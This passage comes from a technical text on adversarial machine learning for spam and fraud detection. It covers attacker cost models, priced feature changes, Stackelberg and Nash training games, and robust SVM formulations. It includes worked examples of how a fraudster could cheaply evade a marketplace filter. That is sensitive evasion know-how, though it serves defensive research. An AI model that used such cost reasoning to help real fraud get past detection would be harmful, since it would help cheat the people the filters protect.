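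The limits in these experiments applied to every training example, including benign ones, so the model was two-sided. Chen and colleagues also describe a conditional version in which benign examples cannot change and the limits for a malicious example depend on its current score, but they did not use it for the Twitter results. In a one-sided model, many of the prices in the table would hardly matter. If a higher value of a feature always makes an account look more like spam, a spammer trying to evade detection would never raise it, so only the price of lowering it would matter.

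### Prices in money

Sorting changes into categories ranks them but does not show whether an attack is profitable. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022), Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso assigned dollar prices to features and a dollar gain to each successful attack. They based some of the prices on darknet market rates at the time and presented others as examples.

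| Data | Examples of prices | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| About 600,000 online payments (IEEE-CIS) | device type $0.10, email domain $0.20, payment card type $20 | amount of the payment |
| About 300,000 loan applications (Home Credit) | hour of application $0.10, phone number $10, car ownership $100, education $1,000 | amount of the loan |
| More than 3,400 Twitter accounts | likes or retweets per tweet $0.025, a tweet or reply by a user $2 | number of followers |

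The gain from a Twitter account is a count of followers, which in effect values each follower at $1.

With prices like these, an attacker's options increase in jumps as the budget grows. For the payments, changing both the device and the email domain costs $0.30, and the next possible purchase is a $20 card. Budgets of $1 and $10 therefore allow the same attacks. With a $10 budget, of which an attacker could spend at most $0.30, attacks succeeded against 45% of the payments that the classifier had labelled correctly, on average across three types of classifier. Raising the budget to $30 increased this to 57%.

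Some prices depend on the starting value. Kireev and colleagues suppose that an applicant can pay $10,000 to move a credit score halfway to its maximum of 1. Raising a score from x to x' then costs

c(x, x') = $10,000 · log₂[(1 − x) / (1 − x')]

Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000, and so does raising it from 0.9 to 0.95. No amount of money can raise it to 1. Kireev and colleagues do not present this as how agencies actually calculate scores, but rising prices near the top are believable for many kinds of reputation.

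The defender can also use dollar gains to set the attacker's budget. An attacker who wants a profit of at least τ from an input worth g will spend at most g − τ on it. With τ = 0, a fraudster would spend up to $200 to get a $200 payment accepted and up to $2,000 for a $2,000 payment. A single budget for every input doesn't reflect this difference. On the Twitter accounts, the attacker could disguise 80% of the correctly classified accounts with a fixed budget of $1,000, but only 22% for no more than each account was worth.

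Kireev and colleagues estimated that each successful attack on an undefended classifier made an average profit of about $10 to $125 for the payments, depending on the classifier, and $400,000 to $600,000 for the loans. Prices between 10 cents and $1,000 hardly deter an attacker who expects to make that much, so the results for loans depend far more on the assumed gain than on the prices.

Training with a single budget did little to protect the loan classifiers from a profit-seeking attacker, and in some settings the attacker's profit rose. Training with budgets that varied with the attacker's gain protected them better against this attacker and about as well overall against attackers with a fixed budget. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend such budgets when the defender does not know what the attacker wants.

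Another error comes from the defender's search for the cheapest attack. A fast search sometimes misses that attack, so the defender overestimates the attacker's costs. Kireev and colleagues used one such search, which repeatedly makes the change with the largest effect on the score per dollar. Its median attack on the payments cost no more than the true minimum, but the average cost was 1.8 times the minimum, and a few attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum.

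### Measuring effort without prices

Many defenders have no price list and no expert to draw one up. Ben-Tov and colleagues designed their *CaFA* attack for this situation, and it measures effort using only the data. For numerical features, the measure is the largest change as a share of the feature's range:

maxⱼ |x'ⱼ − xⱼ| / Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the difference between the feature's largest and smallest values. The attack usually keeps this below 1/30. If web addresses in the data run from 12 to 252 characters, for example, it can lengthen or shorten an address by up to 8. The second measure is the number of features changed. After finding a successful attack, the program freezes the feature that contributes least and tries again, continuing until it can do no better or reaches a set number of rounds.

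Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this on data about phishing sites, bank customers and personal incomes, with 10 to 13 features each. Successful attacks that also obeyed the extracted rules for valid records changed 15–30% of the features on average, or roughly two to four. Freezing features reduced the number changed by up to half. In a small case study, the researchers took 11 real phishing sites that their detector had caught and tried to make the suggested changes by hand. The best version of the attack worked for six of them. Because effort was limited, the changes to an address were small enough not to require buying a new domain, and the altered pages looked the same to visitors.

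The measure is convenient, but it misses distinctions that matter to a fraudster. It counts a change of device type the same as a change of payment card, although Kireev and colleagues price the first at 10 cents and the second at $20. It also treats raising a feature the same as lowering it. A single extreme record can stretch the range and make the limit too loose. If one payment of $30,000 appears among thousands below $500, a limit of 1/30 allows a change of about $1,000, which is more than the full amount of almost every payment. These measures are a reasonable way to compare attacks across data sets, but a defender who knows even roughly what the changes cost should use that knowledge.

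### A pricing table for a fraudulent account

The prices in this example are invented. An online marketplace scores seller accounts and blocks those that score above 5. A fraudster's account scores 9, so the fraudster must lower the score by at least 4 points to avoid being blocked.

| Feature | Price to raise | Price to lower | Change that helps the fraudster | Fall in score | Price per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
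| Email domain | $0.20 for any change | $0.20 for any change | switch once | 0.5 | $0.40 |
| Messages to buyers, per 10 a day | $0 | $3 in lost sales | lower by up to 20 | 1 per 10 messages | $3 |
| Similarity of listing text to known scams | $0 | $5 | rewrite once | 1.5 | $3.33 |
| Account age, per month | $2 | impossible | raise by up to 6 months | 0.5 per month | $4 |
| Payment card type | $20 for any change | $20 for any change | switch once | 2 | $10 |

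The cheapest evasion is to switch the email domain, send 20 fewer messages a day and rewrite the listing. This lowers the score by exactly 4 and costs $0.20 + $6 + $5 = $11.20. If the fraudster expects to make $40 from the account and wants a profit of at least $30, the budget is $10 and the account stays blocked. If the fraudster expected to make $60 and wanted the same minimum profit, the budget would be $30 and the fraudster would go ahead.

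As under Lowd and Meek's weighted cost, the fraudster changes the features with the lowest price per point of score, and so keeps the same payment card even though changing it would have a large effect on the score. A defender could make evasion more expensive by moving weight from the email domain to the card, provided the card distinguishes fraudulent from honest sellers well enough.

The $3 for sending fewer messages is lost income rather than a payment. The defender can estimate it roughly from past fraud cases by dividing the takings by the number of messages. The defender can also record a low and a high estimate for each entry and repeat the calculation with both, to find the prices that could change the outcome and deserve more research.

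### When a price falls

Prices go out of date. A language model, for instance, can reword an email or a listing for far less than a human writer would charge. Suppose this cuts the price of rewriting the listing in the example from $5 to $0.05. The cheapest evasion then costs $6.25 instead of $11.20, so the fraudster with a $10 budget can afford it. The same budget can now lower a score by up to 4.5 points instead of 3, so accounts scoring up to 9.5 can evade the filter, compared with 8 before.

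The fraudster still has a $10 limit, but a defender who had converted it into a number of edits would now have the wrong number. If the price per word fell to a tenth, the spammer of Dalvi and colleagues could add 200 words to an email within the budget that previously covered 20. If cost instead grows with the square of the change, the same fall in price would let the spammer move a feature only about 3.2 times as far. How quickly an old budget becomes unsafe therefore also depends on how the defender assumes cost grows with the size of the change.

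The price of changing an email includes both the work of rewriting it and any sales lost because the new version is less persuasive. If the work costs 10 cents per email and the lost sales 50 cents, making the work free lowers the total only from 60 cents to 50. The total falls further if the new text sells as well as the old. The defender should therefore estimate the two parts separately instead of applying a fall in writing costs to the whole price.

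Language models also leave many other features as hard to change as before. An attacker can't use one to make a new account six months old or to obtain a payment card. The Twitter detector of Chen and colleagues relied mostly on features of servers and redirections because spammers can easily change the words of a tweet. Language models make rewriting even easier, which strengthens that argument.

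Kireev and colleagues point out that the defender needs only a lower bound on prices, because a classifier that withstands attackers at those prices also withstands attackers who face higher ones. Their training method applies the same idea to features with several possible values by charging the attacker the price of the cheapest alternative for any change. If switching to one type of card costs $20 and to another $80, training assumes $20 for both. A falling price is dangerous because it can drop below the bound without any visible change in the classifier. Setting the bound well below today's price leaves room for such a fall but risks more errors on ordinary inputs.

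The most cautious bound is zero for every feature the attacker can alter, which in practice means removing those features. Kireev and colleagues measured how this would affect accuracy. For the Twitter accounts, accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so there was little reason to keep the features and track their prices. It fell from 75.5% to 68.5% for the payments and from 68.0% to 55.6% for the loans. The loan result is not far above the 50% that guessing would give, so a lender would have to keep at least some of those features and update their prices as the market changes.

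## Training against a squared l2 cost

Once a cost function is chosen, the defender can train a classifier that anticipates the attacker's best response. For most costs, this means solving the attacker's problem for every candidate classifier. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer showed that a squared l2 cost makes the response simple enough to include in the training problem with one extra variable per email. In their model, the Stackelberg prediction game, the attacker modifies legitimate emails as well as spam. How much this matters depends partly on the classifier's intercept, which their paper leaves out.

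### One sender for all the mail

The game has two players. The recipient trains a filter that gives an email with features x the score w·x and blocks it if the score is positive. A single imaginary sender stands for everybody who sends mail, honest or not. After seeing w, this sender changes each of the n training emails from xᵢ to x'ᵢ so as to

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ [ ℓᵃ(w·x'ᵢ) + (ρ/2)‖x'ᵢ − xᵢ‖² ]

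where ℓᵃ is the sender's loss from an email's score, ρ is the penalty weight and ‖x'ᵢ − xᵢ‖ is the l2 distance. The transformation cost is therefore ρ/2 times the average squared distance.

Each email appears in only one term of the sum and the emails share no budget, so the sender can deal with them one at a time, exactly as n separate senders would. Brückner and Scheffer let each email have a different importance, since some senders lose more than others when a filter blocks them, but they set these equal in their experiments. They mention that an application might forbid changes to legitimate mail, but the cost they analyse allows them.

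### The reply along w

As before, the best reply under an l2 cost is a step directly against w. Setting the derivative of the sender's problem to zero gives the length of the step:

x'ᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw, where τᵢ = −(1/ρ) · (slope of ℓᵃ at the new score)

If the sender dislikes high scores, the slope is positive and τᵢ is negative. The new score is w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖². A filter may have half a million features, but once w is known, the only unknown in the sender's response is τᵢ.

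The slope depends on the new score, which depends on τᵢ, so the sender has an equation to solve. If f is the original score and s the new one, it is

s + (‖w‖²/ρ) · (slope of ℓᵃ at s) = f

The slope of a convex loss never falls as s increases. The left side therefore always rises with s and equals f at exactly one point, so the sender has one best reply. If the loss is not convex, the equation may have several solutions.

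### From two levels to one

Theorem 1 of the 2011 paper puts this reply into the defender's problem. With ℓ for the filter's loss and μ for the strength of its ordinary regularisation, the defender has to

minimise over w and τ₁, …, τₙ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (μ/2)‖w‖²

subject to τᵢ = −(1/ρ) · (slope of ℓᵃ at w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖²) for every i

The sender's minimisation has gone, and n equations have replaced it. Any solution gives an equilibrium of the original game.

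The theorem requires a sender's loss that is convex and has a continuous slope, and an unrestricted feature space, in which every point represents some possible email. Real email does not meet the second requirement. If the features record which words occur, a finite vocabulary allows only a finite number of feature vectors, and no further mapping of those vectors can fill a continuous space. The sender in the theorem can therefore move an email to a point that represents no possible email, as with the unrealisable changes to programs described earlier.

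The new problem is still not convex, because w and the τᵢ multiply each other. Brückner and Scheffer solve it by sequential quadratic programming, which repeatedly replaces the objective with a quadratic approximation and the constraints with linear ones, solves that easier problem and moves to its solution. This method requires smoother losses than the theorem does. The filter's loss must be twice continuously differentiable, and the sender's three times. Under these conditions, the method finds a point that satisfies the standard conditions for a local optimum, which need not be the best filter overall.

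The method also works with kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two emails and let a linear method draw curved boundaries. The experiments instead used a linear kernel to reduce the number of coordinates needed to describe each email. They represented each email by its similarities to the training emails, so a filter trained on 400 emails needed at most 400 coordinates rather than hundreds of thousands.

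### Three kinds of sender

Brückner and Scheffer work out the game for the three sender's losses described earlier.

In the worst-case version, the sender's loss is the negative of the filter's, which breaks the theorem's convexity condition for any useful filter loss. Suppose the filter uses the hinge loss, ‖w‖² = 4 and ρ = 2. The sender then lowers the score of a spam email by 2 if it starts at 1.99, but leaves an email that scores 2.01 unchanged because disguising it isn't worth the penalty. A tiny change to w can therefore cause a sudden change in an email, so a method that relies on smooth changes fails. The paper therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on how far each email can move. Training then alternates between finding the most harmful permitted changes and adjusting w. With the hinge loss, this is an existing method, the SVM for invariances.

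The linear version has ℓᵃ(z) = z, so every τᵢ is −1/ρ and every score falls by the same amount, κ = ‖w‖²/ρ. If the filter uses the hinge loss, an email incurs no loss when

w·x ≥ 1 + κ for spam, and w·x ≤ −(1 − κ) for legitimate mail

These are the constraints of another existing method, the SVM with uneven margins, which requires a margin of 1 + κ on one class and 1 − κ on the other. As ρ grows, κ shrinks to zero and the constraints become those of the ordinary SVM.

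The paper attributes the uneven margins to spam varying greatly and needing more room, while legitimate mail hardly changes. That doesn't fit the linear version, in which both move equally far. Legitimate mail gets the smaller margin because, in the model, its senders also lower its score. If they left it unchanged, its margin should be 1. For example, with ‖w‖² = 4 and ρ = 2, κ is 2, and a legitimate email with a score of +1 fully satisfies its constraint, but the filter will block it if its sender changes nothing.

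The logistic version uses ℓᵃ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), which meets all the conditions of the theorem and of the solution method. The next table gives the new scores under the linear and logistic losses, again with ‖w‖² = 4 and ρ = 2.

| Original score | New score, linear sender | New score, logistic sender |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 0 | −2 | −0.67 |
| −3 | −5 | −3.09 |

The word counts reported earlier suggest that the logistic version is close to a one-sided model, but the sender responds to the score, not the label. The sender therefore moves a newsletter with a score of 0 as far as a spam email with the same score, and these borderline emails influence the boundary most.

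### Adding an intercept

The filter in the 2011 paper has no separate intercept, the constant b that most linear classifiers add to the score. An intercept cannot be treated as an extra feature in this game, because the sender could change it. The score can instead be w·x + b, where the sender cannot change b and b is not regularised, as in a standard SVM.

The linear sender still moves every email by −w/ρ. After the move, an email that started at x has the score

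w·x + b − ‖w‖²/ρ

The last two terms sum to b' = b − ‖w‖²/ρ, which is the same for every email of either class. For any w, the defender can obtain any b' by choosing b, so training over w and b' is the ordinary problem without an attacker and gives the same weights. The defender then sets b = b' + ‖w‖²/ρ, which only makes the filter stricter. This holds for any loss function, as long as all emails have the same importance and the same penalty weight.

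If the linear model has an intercept b, the two-sided game is equivalent to training an ordinary classifier and lowering its threshold by ‖w‖²/ρ. If the attacker modifies only spam, the extra term appears only in the spam scores, so b cannot absorb it and w has to change too.

A case with one feature makes this concrete. A legitimate email is at 0 and a spam email at 3, ρ is 2, and the filter must have a hard margin, meaning that after the sender's reply the legitimate email scores at most −1 and the spam at least 1. Among the filters that achieve this, the defender wants the smallest w. With no attack, w has to raise the score by 2 over a distance of 3, so w = 2/3. If only spam moves, it moves to 3 − w/2, and the condition becomes

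w(3 − w/2) = 2, or w² − 6w + 4 = 0

The smaller solution is w = 3 − √5 ≈ 0.764.

| Who moves | w | Threshold | Legitimate email after the reply | Spam after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.667 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Only spam | 0.764 | 1.31 | 0 | 2.62 |
| Both, downwards | 0.667 | 1.17 | −0.33 | 2.67 |

The threshold is always halfway between the two emails after the attacker responds. If only spam moves but the defender trains with the two-sided cost, the defender sets the threshold at 1.17 instead of 1.31, which leaves too small a margin for legitimate mail.

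The larger w in the one-sided case also gives spam more reason to move, because this sender cares about every point of score. The spam moves by 0.38 instead of 0.33. If ρ is below 8/9, the one-sided problem has no solution, because any w large enough to separate the two emails also makes the spam move too close to the legitimate one. The two-sided problem always has a solution, because the distance between the emails stays the same however far they move. Easy success in training under the two-sided cost is therefore no evidence that the filter could cope when only spammers move.

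With more emails and features, w still grows longer without changing direction when only spam moves and the margin is hard. If the filter allows some training errors, the extra length also changes the balance between those errors and the regularisation, so the direction can change too. For the logistic sender, the cancellation fails even in the two-sided game, because emails with different scores move by different amounts.

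### Tests on later spam

The experiments of 2011 used four collections of email.

| Collection | Emails | Features | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email provider | 169,612 | 541,713 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Public mailing lists, with spam from a spam trap | 128,117 | 266,378 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| The researchers' own mail and newsletters | 108,178 | 582,100 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
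| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | 214,839 | April to July 2007 |

Brückner and Scheffer set aside the 4,000 oldest emails in each collection for training. They drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from these, trained every method on them, and repeated this 20 times with new draws. They divided each collection's later emails into 20 consecutive blocks, 80 in all, and measured each method's F-measure on every block. The F-measure combines the share of spam caught with the share of emails marked as spam that are spam. A method got a win over another on a block if its F-measure was higher and the difference was significant in a paired t-test.

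The next table lists wins first, then losses. The last row and column are for Nash logistic regression, which comes from a version of the game where both players move at once.

| Method | Against SVM | Against logistic regression | Against Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, worst-case | 50:8 | 29:0 | 2:57 |
| Stackelberg, linear | 54:6 | 48:6 | 17:33 |
| Stackelberg, logistic | 69:6 | 57:5 | 16:14 |
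| Nash logistic regression | 72:0 | 72:0 | – |

The logistic version won more often than it lost against every other method. It clearly beat the two filters that do not account for the sender. It also beat the worst-case version by 48 to 9, which supports the argument that spammers are not trying to harm the filter as much as possible. Its lead over Nash logistic regression is too small to mean much, and the Nash filter never lost to an ordinary one.

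On TREC 2007 most methods performed about equally well. Brückner and Scheffer attribute this to the collection period of only three months, which probably left the training and test emails with nearly the same distribution and little change to anticipate. This explanation is reasonable, but it applies to any kind of change, and over several years spam changes because of new products and shifts in language as well as spammers' reactions to filters. The spammers in these collections had also never encountered the filters being tested. The results therefore support using the game to train filters that stay effective for longer, but they are weaker evidence that a squared l2 cost describes spammers' behavior.

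The way the researchers set the penalty weights supports the same conclusion. They used cross-validation, which trains on part of the training sample and tests on the rest. Both parts come from the same old mail, so the procedure could not measure how much future spammers would change their emails. It chose values that made the filter generalise well from 400 emails. In a separate test on the provider's mail, with training sets of 50 to 3,200 emails, the advantage of the linear and logistic versions was largest with small training sets. It shrank as the sets grew, while the gap in training time widened. The linear version was the fastest of the game-based methods.

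The experiment did not compare the linear version against an ordinary SVM with a lowered threshold, which would be the obvious comparison given the result for the intercept. A defender who repeats the experiment should include it, since it takes almost no extra work.

### When both players move at once

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, study the game in which neither player moves first. They give conditions under which it has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and algorithms that find it. They derive two filters from this, Nash logistic regression and the Nash SVM.

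The mathematical difference is that the defender now chooses the best w for the emails as they are, without accounting for how the emails would change if w changed.

The one-feature example shows why uniqueness matters. When only spam moves, w must satisfy the same equation as before, w² − 6w + 4 = 0, but now both solutions are equilibria.

| Equilibrium | w | Threshold | Spam moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
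| Gentle weights, small disguise | 0.764 | 1.31 | 2.62 |
| Steep weights, large disguise | 5.236 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

A defender who moves first picks the smaller w and gets the upper row. If both players move simultaneously, the game does not determine which row each plays. If the defender plays the upper row and the spammer plays the lower row, the spam arrives at 0.38, far below the threshold of 1.31, and gets through. Conditions like those of Brückner and colleagues rule out such mismatches by guaranteeing a single equilibrium.

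The Stackelberg game also allows for spammers who test the filter, which is an advantage in theory. It made no visible difference in the 2011 experiments, perhaps because the recorded spammers were not reacting to either filter.

### Faster solvers for squared losses

Sequential quadratic programming copes with a few hundred emails but becomes slow with many thousands. Most of the later progress has come from a special case in which both players have squared losses. The data provider, as these papers call the sender, wants the prediction for example i to be zᵢ and chooses x'ᵢ to

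minimise (w·x'ᵢ − zᵢ)² + γ‖x'ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

with γ as the penalty weight. The learner minimises the squared difference between w·x'ᵢ and the true value yᵢ. The reply is again a step along w, and the new prediction has an explicit formula:

w·x'ᵢ = (w·xᵢ + αzᵢ) / (1 + α), where α = ‖w‖²/γ

It is a weighted average of the original prediction and the one the provider wants. If ‖w‖² = γ, the provider gets exactly halfway.

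Putting this formula into the learner's loss gives a non-convex problem that can still be solved exactly. A 2020 method did so by bisection, solving about 30 large optimisation problems per run. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with a single problem, then reduced that to a much smaller one called a second-order cone program. The paper reported that this was up to 20,000 times faster than bisection. In the test that gave this figure, with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, bisection took 7,496 seconds and the cone program took 0.37. The figure excludes a matrix decomposition that the new method needs first, which took 0.41 seconds. Including it, the new method was almost 10,000 times faster. On a data set of 1,599 wines, it was also faster and more accurate than the 2011 formulation.

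The decomposition becomes the bottleneck when there are many features. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, removed it by a change of variables. They define

u = 2w / (√γ(1 + α)) and v = (α − 1) / (α + 1)

The new prediction becomes (1 + v)zᵢ/2 + (√γ/2)u·xᵢ, which is linear in u and v, and the constraint linking α and w becomes ‖u‖² + v² = 1. The two-level game is now a least-squares problem whose solution must lie on the unit sphere. The time to solve it to a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in the data.

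*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) presents the most recent solver. It keeps two copies of the solution, one that fits the data and one that lies on the sphere, and repeatedly adjusts them until they match. Each round solves a system of linear equations with the same matrix, so the program has to factorise that matrix only once. The table gives running times in seconds. The iterative solver in the table is the kind that the 2022 reformulation made possible.

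| Data | Examples × features | Cone program | Iterative solver | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 5,000 × 10,000 | 27.2 | 4.9 | 12.5 |
| Dense | 20,000 × 10,000 | 31.1 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| Very sparse | 15,000 × 30,000 | 342.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Very sparse | 90,000 × 30,000 | 489.8 | 2.8 | 9.0 |

In the third row, the new method was about 500 times faster than the cone program but only twice as fast as the iterative solver. In the other rows, it was slower than the iterative solver. The sparse data averaged three non-zero features per example, far fewer than the number of different words in most emails. The new method's speed also depends on a setting the user has to choose. Either of the two newer methods would probably be fast enough for a spam filter, and the choice between them matters less than whether squared losses suit the problem.

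A squared loss often does not suit security problems, where an attacker such as a spammer just wants a score below a threshold. It penalises predictions on either side of the target zᵢ, so a spammer whose email already scores below zᵢ would edit it to score higher. Setting zᵢ to the true value for legitimate mail does not leave that mail unmodified either, because its senders would then edit their emails to bring the prediction closer to the true value. The real data in these studies concern wine quality, blog comments, insurance and building costs, where somebody wants a particular number.

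### Solvers for other losses and distances

For other losses, researchers have returned to the two-level problem. The 2025 paper *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* replaces it with a smooth approximation and updates the filter and the attack together, one small step at a time. It also compares this method with the 2011 approach and with ordinary training, on spam from sources the filter had not seen. The table gives the average accuracy over four collections, including the one used for training, with a logistic-type loss for both players.

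| Training collection | Ordinary training | 2011 approach | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2006 | 73.6% | 82.6% | 83.1% |
| TREC 2007 | 57.6% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Enron | 71.3% | 76.8% | 77.4% |
| Ling-Spam | 52.8% | 72.9% | 72.9% |

Both game-based filters did much better than the ordinary one and performed similarly to each other. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the solver, because the 2025 method also measured the attacker's changes differently, using only the main directions in which the emails vary.

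The accuracy and F1 scores imply that the ordinary filters trained on TREC 2007 and Ling-Spam each gave nearly all the emails in the other three collections the same label. A badly placed threshold produces this kind of failure. Some of the game's advantage may therefore come from moving the threshold, which a defender could do directly with a few labelled emails from the new source.

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, point out that the convexity condition also restricts the choice of distance, because the 2011 solution method needs a strongly convex cost such as the squared l2 distance. They wanted to use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, because language models such as BERT turn texts into vectors in which similar meanings have similar directions. In their example, a phishing email still has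 a similarity of 0.992 to the original after "compromised" is changed to "in danger" and "recover" to "fix". A string of random letters evades their example filter more successfully, but its similarity is only 0.735. They therefore let the attacker make any change that keeps the similarity above a limit, and solve the resulting problem without assuming convexity.

Benfield and colleagues trained filters on the 2,000 oldest items in each of two collections, one of emails and one of product reviews, and tested them year by year. The 2011 model beat ordinary logistic regression in many years on the emails but had difficulty beating it on the reviews. The new model generally did better on both. They suggest that the l2 distance may explain the older model's weaker results on the reviews.

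The distance is unlikely to be the whole reason. For two vectors of the same length L, the squared l2 distance is 2L²(1 − cosine similarity), so the two measures rank edits in the same order unless an edit changes the vector's length. The new model also lets the attacker alter at most ten training examples, whereas in the 2011 game all of them are moved. In addition, the published comparison uses the best settings for each test year, which a defender could not know in advance.

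Benfield and colleagues' 2024 model drops the convexity condition in another way, and its performance similarly depends on its settings. It lets the attacker generate new spam or fake reviews instead of moving existing examples. The 2011 model did better on the reviews from 2004 to 2006, while the 2024 model did better at every setting on those from 2012 to 2014. The best results came when generated examples made up only 5% or 7.5% of the malicious training data, and the filter's quality varied considerably with the starting point of the search. The squared l2 cost excludes many plausible attackers, but it gives each email a single reply that the defender can calculate.

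## Training when only malicious inputs move

The squared l2 game trains a filter on legitimate mail that its senders have supposedly rewritten. In a one-sided model, the defender trains on legitimate mail as it is and on spam as the spammer would rewrite it. For a filter that blocks an email x if its score f(x) is above 0, the task is to

minimise over w: Σ over benign i of ℓ(f(xᵢ), −1) + Σ over malicious i of ℓ(f(O(w, xᵢ)), +1) + μ‖w‖

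where O(w, xᵢ) is the attacker's best reply to the filter, starting from the malicious email xᵢ, and the last term is ordinary regularisation. This total is the one-sided adversarial risk. Li and Vorobeychik call O an oracle and allow it to be any procedure that returns the version the attacker would send. It could represent a spammer with a budget, one who trades cost against score, or a model fitted to how people actually behave.

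In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik also multiplied the benign sum by α and the malicious sum by 1 − α. With α = 10/11, for example, a unit of loss on a legitimate email counts ten times as much as a unit of loss on spam.

How hard the risk is to minimise depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose a spam email scores 3 and the filter uses the hinge loss, which for spam is max(0, 1 − score). The table compares an attacker who wants to evade the filter at the lowest cost with one who wants to maximise the filter's loss.

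| Most the attacker can lower the score | Cheapest evasion: final score (loss) | Highest loss: final score (loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 3 (0) | 0.1 (0.9) |
| 3.1 | 0 (1) | −0.1 (1.1) |
| 5 | 0 (1) | −2 (3) |

With the first attacker, the loss jumps from 0 to 1 once the cost of evasion is low enough. With the second, it rises smoothly, which makes training easier. But the second attacker's smooth loss is almost three times as high in the last row as in the row above, even though the filter misses the same single email in both. Li and Vorobeychik consider such worst-case models too conservative, particularly with the hinge loss.

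### A convex version for worst-case attackers

In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (2012), Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues train an SVM against an attacker who can modify only malicious examples. The attacker moves each one to wherever its hinge loss is highest, within separate limits for each feature, so the attacker's problem is linear once the SVM's weights w are fixed. Zhou and colleagues replace this problem with its dual, an equivalent minimisation, which lets them combine it with the SVM's training in a single convex problem.

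They propose two sets of limits. In the free-range model, each feature can move a fixed share of the way to its highest or lowest value. In the restrained model, the attacker moves towards a typical benign input t, and feature j can close at most this share of the gap:

C_ξ · (1 − C_δ · |tⱼ − xⱼ| / (|tⱼ| + |xⱼ|))

where C_ξ and C_δ are settings between 0 and 1. The next table gives some of the accuracies from 2012 on a collection of 350,000 web pages, with C_δ = 1 in the restrained model. In these tests, the attacker moved each spam page part of the way towards a randomly chosen normal page.

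| Training | No attack | Moved 30% | Moved 50% | Moved 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 87.4% | 76.9% | 64.4% | 53.4% |
| Free-range, 10% | 81.4% | 79.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |
| Free-range, 90% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 85.5% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 64.1% |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.9 | 82.2% | 80.3% | 74.9% | 67.1% |

The 90% free-range filter has the same accuracy however far the spam moves, so it almost certainly gives every page the same label. When there is no attack, the restrained model keeps its accuracy on these pages only at its mildest settings. At C_ξ = 0.9 it loses about five percentage points, contrary to Zhou and colleagues' claim that it loses nothing without an attack.

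The restrained formula also has a problem with text. If a word is absent from a spam email, xⱼ is 0 and the fraction in the formula equals 1. With C_δ = 1, the attacker then cannot add the word, even though Zhou and colleagues give adding harmless words as their example of evasion. A defender whose features are words should therefore set C_δ below 1.

### Turning the attacker's choice into constraints

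Li and Vorobeychik handle the jump in the loss with a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers. The program covers linear filters with the hinge loss and an l1 regulariser.

The program works from a list of possible attacks, each a complete set of feature values Tₐ. For every attacker i and attack a, the computer works out the cost cₐᵢ in advance and checks whether it is within the budget. Two kinds of yes-or-no variable then describe what happens under a given filter: rₐ is 1 if the filter accepts attack a, and zₐᵢ is 1 if attacker i chooses it. The main constraints are

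Σₐ zₐᵢ = 1 for every attacker i

Σₐ zₐᵢcₐᵢ ≤ c_bᵢ + M(1 − r_b) for every attacker i and attack b

where M is a very large number. If the filter accepts attack b, the last term vanishes, and the attacker's choice cannot cost more than b. If the filter blocks b, M makes the limit so high that it has no effect. When the chosen attack is over budget, the program uses the score of the original email instead.

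That score is not linear because it contains products of z and the weights. The program replaces each product zₐᵢwⱼ with a new variable and adds four inequalities that force the variable to equal wⱼ when zₐᵢ is 1 and 0 when zₐᵢ is 0.

The program printed in the 2018 paper needs another constraint. Suppose three attacks cost 1, 2 and 4, and the filter blocks only the first. The attacker should choose the second, but the printed constraints also permit the first, because it costs less than either accepted attack. A solver minimising the defender's loss would therefore select the first, even though the filter blocks it. Requiring zₐᵢ ≤ rₐ prevents this, provided that the attacker's options also include giving up, which must always be available and cost just above the budget. The printed program also gives positive scores to benign emails, whereas the paper's text gives them to malicious ones.

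Thirty yes-or-no features allow about a billion possible attacks, and each malicious email in the training data adds another attacker. Li and Vorobeychik reduce both numbers. They sort the malicious emails into 100 clusters and use the mean of each cluster as the ideal instance of one representative attacker. In the 2014 experiments, 80 to 100 clusters gave nearly the best performance and saved a lot of time. However, a cluster mean is not a real email. If 60% of a cluster's emails contain "winner", the representative's value for that word is 0.6 rather than 0 or 1.

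Constraint generation shortens the list of attacks. The program starts with a few random attacks and finds the best filter against them. Each representative attacker then computes an attack in response to that filter, and the program adds the new attacks to the list and solves the problem again. It stops when no attacker produces a new attack.

Li and Vorobeychik described the result as locally optimal in 2014 and as optimal in 2018. The earlier description is safer because the attackers' search for a low-cost evasion is approximate. A short list of attacks can also make a filter look worse than it is, if it includes an attack that greatly lowers the score but omits a lower-cost one that barely crosses the boundary. The program might then reject a good filter early on and never return to it.

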